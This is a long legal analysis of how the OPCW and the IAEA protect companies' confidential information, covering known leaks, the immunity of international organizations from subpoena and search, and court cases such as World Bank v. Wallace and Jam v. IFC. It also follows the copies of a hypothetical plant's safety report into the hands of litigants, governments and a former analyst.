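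The OPCW can also keep protecting information that is already public. One of the eight countries that have declared chemical weapons asked for its name to be treated as highly protected, so the OPCW's annual report refers to it only as "a State Party". Reference works on arms control have identified the country as South Korea for years. The same could happen to a company if its customers, suppliers or former employees revealed information that the OPCW was still protecting.

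### Leaks and allegations at the IAEA

In November 2012 a group calling itself Parastoo published contact details for more than a hundred experts who had worked with the IAEA, and demanded an investigation of Israel's nuclear activities. The agency confirmed the theft, said the data came from an old server it had already shut down, and reported no sign that the thieves had taken safeguards information. This was a proven leak, but it exposed personal details rather than industrial secrets. Someone could still use the addresses to send the experts convincing false messages and so reach more sensitive files. In 2013 the agency found malicious software on computers in shared areas of its Vienna premises, but reported no harm to its own network.

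Reports to the Board of Governors leak far more often. Journalists regularly describe the agency's confidential reports on Iran within hours of their circulation, and a research institute in Washington has posted many of them in full. Diplomats are the most likely sources, since many governments receive the reports at once, but outsiders can seldom prove who leaked a copy. Iran has complained about these leaks for years. The agency cannot control what delegations do with their copies, but to a company whose plant appears in a report, a leak from an embassy matters about as much as one from the agency.

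One such leak came closer to revealing industrial information. In July 2016 the Associated Press published details of a document in which Iran had told the IAEA how it planned to replace its older centrifuges with more advanced ones after the first ten years of the 2015 nuclear deal. A diplomat had given the document to the news agency, and Iran protested. A rival manufacturer could have learned something from the types and numbers of machines, but the plan was much more useful to governments estimating how fast Iran could make material for a bomb.

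Iran's most serious allegation is that the IAEA gave Israel the names of Iranian nuclear scientists. Attackers killed several of these scientists between 2010 and 2012, and another, Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, in November 2020. Iranian officials made the accusation after some of the earlier killings and again in June 2025, when they claimed to have obtained Israeli documents that proved it. The IAEA has rejected the accusation, and no independent body has confirmed it.

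Israel, which most observers hold responsible for the killings, could have learned the names elsewhere. A United Nations sanctions resolution of March 2007 named Fakhrizadeh publicly, and in 2018 Israeli agents removed a large part of Iran's nuclear archive from a warehouse in Tehran. The killings alone are therefore poor evidence of a leak from the agency, though one remains possible.

Iran's general suspicion of inspectors is easier to understand. In 1999 American officials admitted that their intelligence services had used the United Nations Special Commission, which was disarming Iraq, as cover for spying on Iraqi communications. The Special Commission relied heavily on staff and equipment lent by governments. The IAEA mostly employs its own inspectors, which lowers the risk, but an inspector could still be working for someone else as well.

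### How much a clean record proves

There is no publicly confirmed case of a company losing business because the OPCW or the IAEA leaked its trade secret. Companies have suffered serious losses in other ways. In the mid-1970s A. Q. Khan, a metallurgist at a Dutch subcontractor of the partnership behind the Almelo enrichment plant, took centrifuge designs and the names of suppliers to Pakistan, which used them in its nuclear weapons programme. For a company with thousands of employees and contractors, visits from a few inspectors every few years may add only a little to the risk of losing secrets.

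The clean record is still less reassuring than it sounds, because a stolen process leaves few traces. A leak would enter the record only if the plant's owner noticed that a rival knew too much, suspected the OPCW instead of a former employee, and persuaded the government to complain.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that leaks happen at random at an average rate of *r* a year, and that each has a probability *d* of becoming public. The chance of hearing of none in *T* years is then

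e<sup>−*rdT*</sup>.

The chance of a clean record over the 28 years from 1997 to 2025 falls below 5 percent when *rd* exceeds about 0.107. If every leak became public, a clean record would make it implausible that the OPCW had leaked company secrets more often than about once in nine years. If only one leak in ten became public, the same record would be compatible with roughly one leak a year. The share of leaks that become public, *d*, is unknown, and it is probably lower for a customer list than for a document about Douma that the leaker wanted to make public.

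Companies could judge security better from regular figures on suspected breaches than from an absence of headlines. The OPCW policy requires the director general to report every year on the estimated number of confidential items the secretariat handled, any reported losses, any alleged breaches and the resulting investigations. The Conference noted the report for 2024 in November 2025, and the Executive Council noted the one for 2025 the following March. Neither meeting's official record mentions any debate on the subject, which suggests that no government saw cause for public alarm. A report of twenty investigated allegations and no confirmed breach would be better evidence of security than a report of no allegations, because it would show that people were looking for breaches. The IAEA does not appear to publish a comparable count.

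## Immunity from subpoena and search

A court could also order the OPCW to release the thiodiglycol plant's file from The Hague. Suppose an ink maker sues the plant's owner in an American court, claiming that the thiodiglycol it bought was impure. The ink maker's lawyers learn that OPCW inspectors sampled the same batch, and they subpoena the OPCW for the inspection report. The OPCW's confidentiality rules do not bind the ink maker or the judge, so the OPCW can refuse only if it has immunity, and its immunities differ from country to country.

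### The treaties and the American statute

Most modern grants of immunity follow the Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations, which the General Assembly adopted in 1946. It protects the UN from every form of legal process unless the UN expressly waives the protection in a particular case. It also makes the UN's archives inviolable, along with "all documents belonging to it or held by it". The words "held by it" help companies because they cover documents that a company lends to the UN but still owns.

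A second convention, from 1947, gives similar protection to the specialized agencies, such as WHO and FAO, which have their own founding treaties and a formal link to the UN. The OPCW and the IAEA work closely with the UN but are not part of it or specialized agencies, so neither convention covers them. The IAEA has its own 1959 agreement, which borrows much of the 1947 text and binds the states that accept it. The OPCW relies on the general promise in Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention and on agreements with individual countries.

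The United States ratified the 1946 convention in 1970 but never ratified the 1947 one, as the government notes in a court brief, United States (2026). For most organizations, it relies on the International Organizations Immunities Act of 1945. The President designates the organizations that receive protection by executive order, and the United States must generally participate in an organization for it to qualify. President Eisenhower designated the IAEA in 1957 and President Clinton the OPCW in 1997.

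| | Netherlands | Austria | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPCW | 1997 headquarters agreement and Article VIII | Article VIII and any separate agreement | 1945 act, through the 1997 order; Article VIII |
| IAEA | 1959 agreement and the safeguards agreement | 1957 headquarters agreement | 1945 act, through the 1957 order; the safeguards agreement |

Article VIII may give the OPCW little protection on its own in an American court. It promises the immunities "necessary" for the OPCW's functions, much as the UN Charter does for the UN. The Charter's promise has no direct force in American courts, according to the government's brief, and the UN needed the 1946 convention to make it effective. A judge could well treat Article VIII the same way, so the OPCW's immunity probably depends mostly on the act and the President's order. The American safeguards agreement also applies the act to IAEA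 inspectors and the property they use.

### Suit, search, archives and people

The U.S. Code's *Privileges, exemptions, and immunities of international organizations* reproduces the act's three clauses protecting the organization itself. The first gives a designated organization "the same immunity from suit and every form of judicial process" as foreign governments. A supplier therefore cannot sue the IAEA over an unpaid bill unless it could sue a foreign government in the same situation or the IAEA has expressly waived its immunity, which it can do in the contract.

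The second clause makes the organization's property immune from confiscation, and from search unless the organization expressly waives that immunity. Police therefore may not open a case of OPCW instruments at an American airport to look for evidence.

The third clause is a single sentence: "The archives of international organizations shall be inviolable." It does not define archives or mention waiver. Immunity from search only stops the police from searching an organization's files, whereas inviolability also protects the organization from a subpoena ordering it to hand them over. Kaiser's *Does the Inviolability of Archives Lead to a Catch-22 Situation?* (2017) gives inviolability the same broad scope for international organizations generally as the OPCW's headquarters agreement gives it for the OPCW. Kaiser works at the European Central Bank (ECB), which also has this protection.

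Staff need a fourth protection, because the ink maker's lawyers could otherwise ask an inspector under oath what the report says. A separate section of the act makes an organization's officers and employees, including American citizens, immune from suit and legal process for their official acts. The organization must first notify the State Department of their positions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Immunities Accorded to Foreign Diplomats, Consular Officers, and Employees of International Organizations* (2008). OPCW inspectors have more protection while they are on a mission, because the Chemical Weapons Convention gives their papers the same inviolability as a diplomat's.

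Outside experts have weaker protection. The 1946 convention protects "experts on missions" for the UN, and the International Court of Justice has interpreted this to include people who prepare reports and studies or establish facts. The American act has no such category and does not define "employee". A toxicologist who spends two weeks a year on a UN panel is therefore fairly well protected under the convention, but one who does the same work for an organization covered only by the act might have to persuade a judge that they count as an employee.

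### After the subpoena arrives

The ink maker's first difficulty is that an American subpoena does not normally reach an organization in The Hague that has no American office. Its lawyers would probably have to ask a Dutch court to collect the evidence, and that court would apply the headquarters agreement and refuse. The IAEA has an office in New York, where a litigant could at least try to deliver a subpoena.

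Once a subpoena arrives, the organization has to object. It can ask the State Department to have the government inform the court of its immunity. A federal statute lets the Attorney General send a lawyer to represent American interests in any pending case, usually by filing a written "statement of interest". The organization can also ask the judge to quash the subpoena, normally adding that appearing in court does not waive its immunity. The plant's owner cannot invoke the immunity, because it belongs to the OPCW, and can argue only that the report contains trade secrets or is irrelevant to the case.

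The judge has to decide whether the law covers this organization, whether the report belongs to its archives and whether the organization has waived its protection. If the archives are inviolable and there is no waiver, the judge should quash the subpoena without weighing the ink maker's need for the report. This protection is much stronger than the protective order that the owner of an ordinary trade secret can usually get. An organization that loses on immunity can usually appeal at once, because an appeal after the trial would come too late to protect the documents.

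Only the organization can waive the immunity. At the OPCW, the director general would probably make that decision. If the report is confidential, the plant's government would normally have to consent as well, because a court counts as an outside recipient under the OPCW's confidentiality policy. The owner has no say, so the OPCW could decline to provide the report even if it showed that the disputed batch was pure and the owner wanted the judge to see it.

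### World Bank Group v. Wallace

The Supreme Court of Canada decided the leading case on archives in April 2016. The World Bank's anti-corruption investigators had received tips that executives of SNC-Lavalin, a Canadian engineering company, planned to bribe officials in Bangladesh to win a contract on the multi-billion-dollar Padma bridge. The investigators passed their own reports and the informants' e-mails to the Canadian police, who used them to get permission for wiretaps. One of the accused, Kevin Wallace, asked the trial court to order the bank to produce more of its files so that he could challenge the wiretaps.

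The trial judge agreed, for two reasons, according to Kaiser. The bank could not give the prosecution some documents and withhold other relevant ones. It had also sought benefits from the Canadian proceedings, including access to material the police had seized, so it had to accept the burdens too.

The Supreme Court unanimously reversed this order. The bank's founding articles state that its archives "shall be inviolable", and the judges found that the ordinary meaning of "archives" is not limited to historical or classified papers. The protection covered the bank's current working files and barred compelled production as well as searches. The judges reasoned that the bank has no territory of its own and depends on this protection to work independently of its members. They also held that sharing some documents did not waive the protection of the others, because they feared that an all-or-nothing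 rule would discourage international organizations from helping the police.

The court added that Wallace would have lost even without the immunity. To defeat the wiretaps, he had to show what the police officer who applied for them knew or should have known, and the bank's internal files had little bearing on that.

The judgment binds only Canadian courts, but it interprets wording almost identical to the American act's. Its ruling on partial disclosure is the most useful part for the thiodiglycol plant. If the OPCW gave a prosecutor one page of the inspection report, a court that followed *Wallace* would still treat the rest as immune.

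### Jam v. International Finance Corporation

Three years later, the United States Supreme Court narrowed a different protection, immunity from lawsuits. The International Finance Corporation, the part of the World Bank Group that lends to private companies, had lent $450 million for a coal-fired power plant in the Indian state of Gujarat. Nearby farmers and fishermen sued the corporation in Washington, saying that the plant had polluted the air and water and that the corporation had failed to enforce the environmental conditions of its loan. The lower courts dismissed the case because they considered the corporation's immunity absolute.

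The Supreme Court disagreed by seven votes to one in February 2019. The parties disputed what the 1945 act meant by giving international organizations "the same immunity" as foreign governments. When Congress passed the act, foreign governments had virtually absolute immunity in American courts. The United States has since adopted a more limited rule, now in the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976, which lets people sue foreign governments over their commercial activities, among other exceptions. The corporation argued that the 1945 act gave it the immunity foreign governments had when the act was passed. Chief Justice Roberts held that "the same" immunity means whatever foreign governments have at the time of the lawsuit. Justice Breyer dissented, mainly because he thought the ruling would hamper organizations that do public work through transactions that look commercial, such as loans.

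The OPCW and the IAEA depend on the same clause in the United States, so their immunity from suit there has also been limited since 2019. Rockwood wrote in 2013, without qualification, that national courts have no jurisdiction over the IAEA, which is now too strong for the United States. The limit probably changes little in practice, because inspecting a factory under a treaty is not commerce. But a contract to buy laboratory equipment is commercial, so the seller might now be able to sue.

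*Jam* probably does not affect the archives clause, because the clause makes no comparison with foreign governments. The court's reasoning also supports this reading. Roberts wrote that Congress could have given organizations a fixed level of immunity from suit, and he cited the words "immune from search" as an example of fixed immunity elsewhere in the act. The archives clause is the next sentence. Similarly, foreign governments kept the inviolability of their embassies' archives when they lost their absolute immunity from suit.

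A subpoena is a form of judicial process, so after *Jam* an organization can no longer be sure of defeating one under the first clause and may have to rely on the archives clause alone. The hardest case would be an organization that is defending a commercial lawsuit and refuses to hand over any of its files. A frustrated judge might read "archives" to mean old records, or treat the organization's defence as a waiver. *Jam* never reached that stage, because the trial court dismissed it again in 2020 on the ground that the central conduct had taken place in India. An appeals court agreed the next year.

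### Commission v. Slovenia

In July 2016 Slovenian police searched the country's central bank in Ljubljana and took papers and computer equipment, including the governor's computer. They suspected officials of abusing their positions during a bank rescue in 2013. The European Central Bank protested that some of the material belonged to its archives, which an EU protocol makes inviolable. The European Commission then took Slovenia to the EU's Court of Justice.

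In December 2020 the judges ruled against Slovenia. They defined the EU's archives as documents of any date, type or medium that its institutions have created or received in performing their duties. ECB documents were still protected when held in Ljubljana, because national central banks and the ECB form a single system and have to exchange documents to run it. The investigators took so much material that the judges concluded it must have included ECB documents, even though nobody had listed them. Slovenia had also failed to work with the ECB afterwards to sort out and return them.

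The ruling still lets investigators seize central bank papers that are unrelated to the ECB's tasks. To seize ECB documents, they need the ECB's consent or, if it refuses, permission from the Court of Justice.

This may not apply to the government office that forwards a company's chemical declarations, because the judges relied on the unusually close legal tie between the ECB and the national banks. A ministry in London or Brasília is not part of the OPCW in that way.

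### The cost to defendants and victims

Wallace wanted the World Bank's files to defend himself against a criminal charge. The bank had chosen what to give the police, and a court could not find out what it had left out. This is the main moral objection to inviolable archives, and it also applies to victims of leaks. If a rival obtained the plant's customer list through a leak at the OPCW, the owner would want the secretariat's access log as evidence in a lawsuit against the rival, but the OPCW could withhold the log under the same immunity that protects the list.

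Kaiser accepts that if an accused person can show convincingly that the bank's files contain something in their favour, there may be reasonable doubt about their guilt, and the prosecution would fail. The bank would then have defeated the purpose of its cooperation. On this view, much of the disadvantage falls on the prosecution, which has to prove its case with whatever the organization provides.

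That is roughly how the Padma case ended. In January 2017 the trial judge threw out the wiretap evidence because the tips behind it amounted to "speculation, gossip and rumour". The prosecutors called no witnesses, and Wallace and his co-defendants were acquitted in February. They won without the bank's files, but only after years of proceedings. The presumption of innocence does not help a plaintiff in a civil case, so the plant's owner loses if it cannot prove where the rival got the list.

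Defenders of the immunity reply that organizations can disclose documents voluntarily. Kaiser proposes that national authorities request specific documents and explain why they need them, which would discourage speculative requests. The organization should then provide the documents unless disclosure would harm its interests, for example by revealing confidential information, and should explain any refusal. Kaiser derives these duties from the 1946 convention, which requires the UN to help national authorities with the administration of justice. The World Bank has no such explicit duty, but Kaiser argues that it should accept one if its anti-corruption policy is sincere.

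Kaiser also points out that the law has always kept some evidence from courts, such as what patients tell their doctors. The comparison is limited because a legislature weighed the competing interests before it protected doctors, and it can change the rule. Doctors also don't usually give prosecutors part of a patient's file and withhold the rest.

Voluntary disclosure can work, but sometimes only under pressure. Prosecutors at the International Criminal Court had more than 200 documents that might have helped the defence of Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader. Most came from the UN, which had provided them on condition that they stay secret. The prosecutors could not show the documents even to the judges, who halted the case in June 2008 because a fair trial had become impossible. The UN and the other sources then agreed to let the judges read all of them, and the case resumed that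 November. The judges did not need to order the UN to disclose anything, because they could stop a trial that it wanted to go ahead. The plant's owner would have no such leverage in a dispute over a customer list.

The EU has a better answer because a court, rather than the organization itself, can decide whether information must be disclosed. A Dutch judge investigating fraud over fishing quotas asked the European Commission for its inspectors' reports. When the Commission refused, the judge turned to the Court of Justice. In 1990 the Court ordered the Commission to hand over the reports and let the inspectors testify unless it could show imperative reasons not to. The OPCW and the IAEA have no comparable court. Adding one would be fairer to litigants, but a company could no longer assume that its documents would stay out of a lawsuit.

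Human rights law has put some pressure on immunity from suit. In *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999), the European Court of Human Rights accepted the European Space Agency's immunity in an employment dispute, but considered it important that the two workers had other reasonable ways to protect their rights. Kaiser doubts that this reasoning applies to archives, because their inviolability does not stop a court from hearing the case. This distinction seems too simple, since a claimant whose only proof is in a closed archive may get a hearing but have no evidence to present.

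### The UNRWA lawsuits

A current dispute in the United States tests how much an organization's protection depends on the government in power. It concerns UNRWA, the UN agency that runs schools, clinics and relief programmes for Palestinian refugees. Victims of the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 and their relatives have sued the agency and some of its officials, alleging that they helped Hamas. They claim, among other things, that the agency funnelled $1 billion from a Manhattan bank account towards Hamas's "terror infrastructure", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Accusing UN Agency of Aiding Hamas Attack* (2025).

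In 2024 the Biden administration told the federal court in New York that UNRWA was immune under the 1946 convention. In April 2025 the Trump administration told the same court that UNRWA was not immune, arguing that it was not one of the UN's "subsidiary organs", which the convention protects. These are bodies that the General Assembly or the Security Council creates to help with its work.

Judge Analisa Torres dismissed the case at the end of September 2025. According to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Court Rejects Trump Administration’s Immunity Statement in UNRWA Case*, she found the convention's text unambiguous and gave little weight to either administration's statement. General Assembly resolutions and a March 2025 UN organization chart call UNRWA a subsidiary organ. She also found the officials immune and declined to create an exception for the gravest violations of international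 law. She did not rule on the government's further argument that the agency could not currently qualify under the 1945 act, as the law firm Debevoise notes in *District Court Reaffirms Immunity of UN Subsidiary Organs Under U.S. Law* (2025).

The plaintiffs appealed, and the government supports them. Three former attorneys general also support them, according to Holtzman Vogel, the law firm that filed their brief.

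A second group of plaintiffs sued in Washington in July 2025. In January 2026 the agency asked the judge to dismiss that case, and on 3 April the US government filed the brief mentioned earlier, its fullest argument so far. The government argues that the General Assembly can discuss, recommend, commission studies and approve budgets, but has no power to run schools and clinics. Because the Assembly cannot delegate a power it lacks, the government says, an agency with more than 30,000 employees and a budget of about $1 billion a year cannot be its subsidiary organ. The government also notes that the 1949 resolution creating UNRWA asked states to grant it immunity, and argues that this would have been unnecessary if the convention already covered it.

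The argument has weaknesses. The General Assembly has repeatedly called UNRWA a subsidiary organ, and American courts had not previously asked whether a UN body's daily work resembled the Assembly's debates. The government also wants courts to give "great weight" to its current reading of the convention, although it held the opposite view two years earlier. *On UNRWA's Immunity*, a post on the same blog, argues that courts owe little deference to an inconsistent reading, and that the convention sends disputes of this kind to the International Court of Justice.

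The United States describes UNRWA as unique and says bodies with more typical functions "stand on stronger footing". Commissioning studies is one of the Assembly's listed powers, so a scientific panel it sets up should be safer under this theory than an aid agency. But the theory would still give litigants something new to argue about whenever the Assembly creates an unusual body.

A third lawsuit is under way in Delaware, where the plaintiffs filed *Plaintiffs’ Answering Brief in Opposition to Defendant UNRWA’s Motion to Dismiss* (2026) in January. The Center for Constitutional Rights represents an American charity that is also a defendant, and the timeline in its *Estate of Sivan Sha'arabany, et al. v. UNRWA USA National Committee Inc* lists the last filings in Washington on 24 April 2026. There appears to have been no later ruling on immunity in Washington or in the New York appeal.

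The lawsuits over UNRWA's immunity from suit could also expose its files. If the agency is not part of the UN under the convention, it loses the protection of the convention's archives clause as well as its immunity from suit. No president has designated the agency under the 1945 act, so American law gives it no other protection. The plaintiffs could then demand its personnel files and bank records in discovery.

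A Jerusalem judge rejected UNRWA's claim of immunity and ordered a bank to pay the city about $3 million from the agency's account for unpaid property taxes, according to The Yeshiva World's *UNRWA ACCOUNT TARGETED*.

The OPCW and the IAEA have friendlier hosts and a clearer status. Presidential orders name both of them, so an American litigant could not argue that they are the wrong kind of UN body. But a president can limit or revoke a designation, including the protections in the archives clause, with another order and without asking Congress. When President Reagan designated Interpol, the international police organization, in 1983, he withheld several protections, including immunity from search and the inviolability of its archives. President Obama granted them in 2009.

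Judge Torres's ruling shows that a treaty can still protect an organization after a change of policy, at least in the first court that hears the case. An organization that has only a presidential order is less secure. If a president revoked the IAEA's designation, the act would no longer protect papers in its New York office, including any that companies had supplied while the order was in force. Austria would still protect the originals in Vienna.

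## Copies and people that immunity does not protect

Suppose the thiodiglycol plant is in the United States and a reactor valve fails. The plant loses several tonnes of product, and vapour drifts over nearby houses. The owner's engineers write an internal safety report that covers the fault, two earlier warnings that managers ignored, and the reaction's temperatures and pressures. It ends with a lawyer's opinion on the company's liability. The accident has left the plant's output well below the declared amount, so the owner volunteers the report to the OPCW through the US national authority. With the US government's consent, the secretariat sends it to a few governments that had asked about the shortfall. An analyst who later leaves the OPCW keeps a copy at home. Two years after the accident, the neighbours sue the owner.

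| Copy | A litigant | A legislature | A journalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's original | Yes, through discovery | Yes, by subpoena | No right to it, but may read what the parties file in open court |
| The US government's | Possibly, under the agency's own rules | Yes, on a committee's written request | Probably not, under freedom-of-information exemptions |
| The OPCW's | Only if the OPCW agrees | Only if the OPCW agrees | Only if the OPCW agrees |
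| Other governments' | Depends on each country's law | Depends on each parliament's powers | Usually not, but environmental law may open parts of it |
| The former analyst's | Unsettled in the United States; sometimes barred in England | In practice, yes | No right to it, but may receive a leak |

The inviolability of archives keeps the OPCW's own copy out of reach, but the neighbours don't need that copy.

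### The company's original

In an American federal court, each party must produce the relevant documents in its "possession, custody, or control". The safety report is in the owner's filing system, so the owner has to hand it over. The OPCW's immunity doesn't protect the owner's original, because it covers only documents that the OPCW owns or holds.

St. Regis Paper, an American company, tried a similar defence based on domestic secrecy law. The Federal Trade Commission was investigating St. Regis and demanded the company's file copies of its reports to the Census Bureau. The law forbade the bureau to show these reports to other agencies, and St. Regis argued that its own copies deserved the same protection. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1961 because the law restricted the officials who received the reports and did not mention copies that a company kept.

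The owner would gain nothing by sending the OPCW its only copy. If the owner could get the report back by asking, a judge would probably find that it still controlled the report. If the owner could not get it back, the neighbours could question the engineers under oath, and the judge could punish the owner for disposing of evidence when it expected a lawsuit. If the owner deliberately got rid of an electronic file to keep it from the neighbours, the judge could tell the jury to assume that the file's contents were unfavourable to the owner.

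A foreign secrecy law is not a complete defence either. Two French state-owned aircraft manufacturers, sued over a crash in Iowa, refused to hand over evidence because a French statute made it a crime to do so outside treaty channels. In *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale v. United States District Court* (1987), the Supreme Court held that American judges could still order companies to produce such evidence, but should consider the foreign country's interests. The plant's owner has a weaker argument than the French companies had, because the OPCW's rules do not forbid a company to disclose its own report.

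Even if the NRC bars IAEA inspectors from examining certain drawings, a competitor suing the nuclear company could still demand those drawings in discovery.

Courts have also been reluctant to protect safety reviews merely because they are candid. In *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), an injured seaman wanted the minutes of his ship's safety committee. The shipping company argued that disclosure would discourage honest self-criticism. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, refused to protect routine safety reviews. It held that companies already have many reasons to conduct them, including to avoid accidents and lawsuits.

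A congressional committee could subpoena the original too. Committees have long claimed the right to demand even confidential legal advice, although the Supreme Court remarked in 2020 that people who receive congressional subpoenas can still keep such advice confidential.

### The lawyer's opinion

The last pages of the report are different because American law protects legal advice in two ways. Attorney-client privilege covers what a client and a lawyer tell each other in confidence so that the client can get legal advice. Work-product protection covers material prepared because of an expected lawsuit. Neither protects the underlying facts, so the neighbours can ask an engineer what happened to the valve, even if the engineer also told the company's lawyer.

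A company can lose the privilege by showing the advice to an outsider, which courts call waiver. The Ninth Circuit reasoned in *In re Pacific Pictures Corporation* (2012) that the privilege exists to encourage clients to speak frankly to their lawyers. A client willing to tell outsiders would probably have told the lawyer anyway, so a court has no good reason to keep the evidence secret.

Companies have asked for an exception, known as selective waiver, that would let them show their legal advice to a government agency and still withhold it from everyone else. The leading case in favour is *Diversified Industries v. Meredith* (1978), from the Eighth Circuit, which covers several midwestern states. Diversified had given privileged material to the Securities and Exchange Commission under subpoena, according to JD Supra's *Superman Case Unable to Save Selective Waiver Theory*. The court let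 Diversified keep the privilege against a private plaintiff because it feared that the opposite rule would discourage companies from hiring outside lawyers to investigate wrongdoing.

*Pacific Pictures*, the leading modern case on the other side, grew out of a long dispute over royalties from Superman. Marc Toberoff, a film producer and lawyer, was working with the heirs of Superman's creators when another lawyer took files from him and sent them to the publisher D.C. Comics. Toberoff asked federal prosecutors to investigate the theft. They issued a grand jury subpoena and promised in a letter not to give the documents to private parties "except as may be required by law or court order". Toberoff handed over everything without redactions, and D.C. Comics immediately demanded the same documents.

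The Ninth Circuit agreed with D.C. Comics. It held that selective waiver encourages people to cooperate with the government, which is not the purpose of attorney-client privilege. The judges also noted that Congress had considered a general rule of selective waiver and declined to adopt one. The prosecutors' letter made no difference, because a promise made years after the legal advice could not have encouraged the client to speak frankly when seeking that advice. The subpoena did not make the disclosure involuntary either, because Toberoff had not faced a threat of contempt.

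The Ninth Circuit listed nine other appeals courts that had rejected the theory, so its own ruling brought the total to ten of the thirteen federal appeals courts. Only the Eighth Circuit had accepted it. At least two courts had left open the possibility of an exception for a company that first obtained a confidentiality agreement, but no appeals court had formally adopted such an exception.

The best argument for selective waiver came from Judge Danny Boggs, who dissented when another appeals court rejected it in 2002. He argued that without the exception, companies will show the government less, and private plaintiffs will gain nothing because they would not see the withheld documents either. The Ninth Circuit answered that companies had continued to cooperate even though nearly every court had rejected selective waiver. That is a good answer for companies under investigation, which may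 get a lighter penalty by cooperating, but it is much less convincing for an international body that can neither prosecute a company nor offer it leniency.

No American appeals court appears to have ruled on privileged material sent to an international organization. The owner would probably lose the privilege, because the OPCW is an outsider too and the report reached it through a government office.

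Work-product protection is harder to lose. A company usually loses it only by showing the material to an adversary, or by making it much more likely that an adversary will get it. Showing it to a potential adversary can be enough. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology gave papers to the Defense Department's contract auditors, and the tax authorities then asked for the same papers. In 1997 an appeals court held that MIT had given up both protections. The auditors were potential adversaries because they could have disputed MIT's bills.

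A scientific panel that only studies accidents would probably not count as an opponent, especially if it promised secrecy. The plant's owner has a harder case because it sent the report through the US national authority, and the US government can penalize the company for a false declaration. The safest course would have been to remove the lawyer's opinion before sending the report, because the opinion did not help the OPCW explain the missing tonnes.

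An owner can show a trade secret to people who owe a duty of secrecy, such as licensees, suppliers and regulators, without losing its protection. The temperatures and pressures in the safety report can therefore remain a trade secret after the OPCW receives them under its confidentiality rules, but those rules would probably not preserve the privilege for the lawyer's opinion. Trade-secret status protects the owner mainly against rivals, however, and the neighbours can still obtain the figures in discovery if they are relevant to the accident.

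### The US government's copy

A journalist who hears about the safety report might ask the US government for it under the Freedom of Information Act. According to Counsel Stack's *Freedom of Information Act exemption for certain Convention information*, the exemption in the chemical weapons statute covers confidential business information "reported to, or otherwise acquired by" the government under the statute or the Convention. An annual declaration clearly qualifies. It is less clear whether the safety report does, since no rule required the owner to send it. The government could still argue that it acquired the report under the Convention, because the report explains a declaration.

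If that argument failed, the government could fall back on the act's general exemption for trade secrets and confidential commercial information. A case about nuclear power plants suggests that this would work. A private institute run by American nuclear operators voluntarily gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) its confidential reports on safety problems, on condition that they stay secret. Critical Mass, an anti-nuclear group, asked for the reports. In 1992 the appeals court in Washington held that the NRC could withhold volunteered information that the supplier did not normally release to the public. The judges thought that suppliers might otherwise stop volunteering such information.

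The Supreme Court widened the exemption in 2019, after a South Dakota newspaper asked how much individual shops earned from food stamps. The Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. The owner no longer has to prove that release would cause substantial competitive harm. This helps the plant's owner protect the passage on the ignored warnings, which would embarrass the company but be of little use to a rival.

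These exemptions apply to requests from the public, and a lawsuit has its own rules. The neighbours could request the agency's copy under its procedures for litigants and challenge a refusal in court. They would have little reason to do so unless the company had lost its original or they suspected the company of altering the report.

Congress can obtain the government's copy through the written request described in the statute. PolicyRisk's *Confidentiality of Information* notes that committee members and their staff may pass the information on only as the law allows. The Constitution weakens this restriction by protecting members of Congress from punishment for what they say in official proceedings. Senator Mike Gravel relied on that protection after he read parts of the secret Pentagon Papers into a subcommittee's record in 1971.

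### Copies sent to other governments

A journalist could also request the report from a foreign government that received it. Canada's Access to Information Act requires officials to withhold information they obtained in confidence from an international organization of states, unless the organization consents to disclosure or has already published the information. British law has an exemption for information received in confidence from international organizations, and the Chemical Weapons Act 1996 restricts the disclosure of information obtained under the treaty about a particular business.

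Environmental law could still require Britain to disclose part of its copy. Britain's Environmental Information Regulations override other statutory bans on disclosure, and officials may not use commercial confidentiality to withhold information on emissions. A description of the vapour cloud would probably count as such information. The British government could refuse if disclosure would harm international relations and that harm outweighed the public interest, but the owner could not be sure it would.

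A court must decide whether the foreign copy still belongs to the organization's archives. The leading case arose from the collapse of the International Tin Council, a London organization of governments that bought and sold tin to steady its price. The council ran out of money in October 1985, owing huge sums to banks and metal brokers. In the lawsuits that followed, private parties wanted to use the council's documents against each other. The council intervened in *Shearson Lehman Brothers Inc v Maclaine Watson and Co Ltd* (No. 2) to argue that its official archives were inviolable, so the documents could not be used as evidence.

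Some of the documents had gone to the council's member governments. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided the case in December 1987. Lawyers generally read the judgment to mean that the council was a legal person separate from its members, so a paper the council sent to a member was no longer part of the council's archives and lost their protection.

For the plant's owner, this means a foreign ministry could give the neighbours its copy, and an English court might accept it as evidence. The ministry would be breaking the OPCW's confidentiality rules, but that would not automatically exclude the evidence.

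The OPCW has a better argument than the Tin Council had for protecting the copies it sends to its members. In the UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of Bancoult No 3) v Secretary of State* (2018), Lord Sumption said that a document is part of an embassy's archives if the embassy controls it. He said an embassy can keep control of a document it sends to another government body through the terms on which it sends it, but he did not decide which terms would be enough. The OPCW classifies what it sends and restricts further release, so it could argue that it keeps control of the copies. But Sumption was discussing departments of a single state, and a judge might not extend this reasoning to an organization and its members.

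In the Padma bridge case, the World Bank's own files stayed closed, but the prosecution's duty to disclose evidence to the accused applied to the copies the Bank had given the police.

National parliaments may also ask their own governments for copies. During the Tin Council litigation, a British parliamentary committee wanted the council's documents. In *Trade* (1986), a letter to the MP Kenneth Warren, the trade secretary, Paul Channon, explained why the government could not disclose them. The government kept the papers confidential even from its own parliament, although the council had already collapsed. A government that wanted to expose an organization might hand over its papers.

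### A copy in a former official's hands

The analyst who kept the safety report had no right to it. In *Shearson Lehman*, the parties asked the Lords to consider what would happen if someone had stolen the Tin Council's documents, copied them illicitly, or bribed its staff to get them. Sydney Kentridge, who argued for using the documents, said that inviolability restrained only the authorities of the host state, so even a thief could put a stolen paper in evidence. Lord Bridge rejected this because the rule was meant to protect private communications, and a court would defeat that purpose if it let the thief, or anyone who received the document from the thief, use it.

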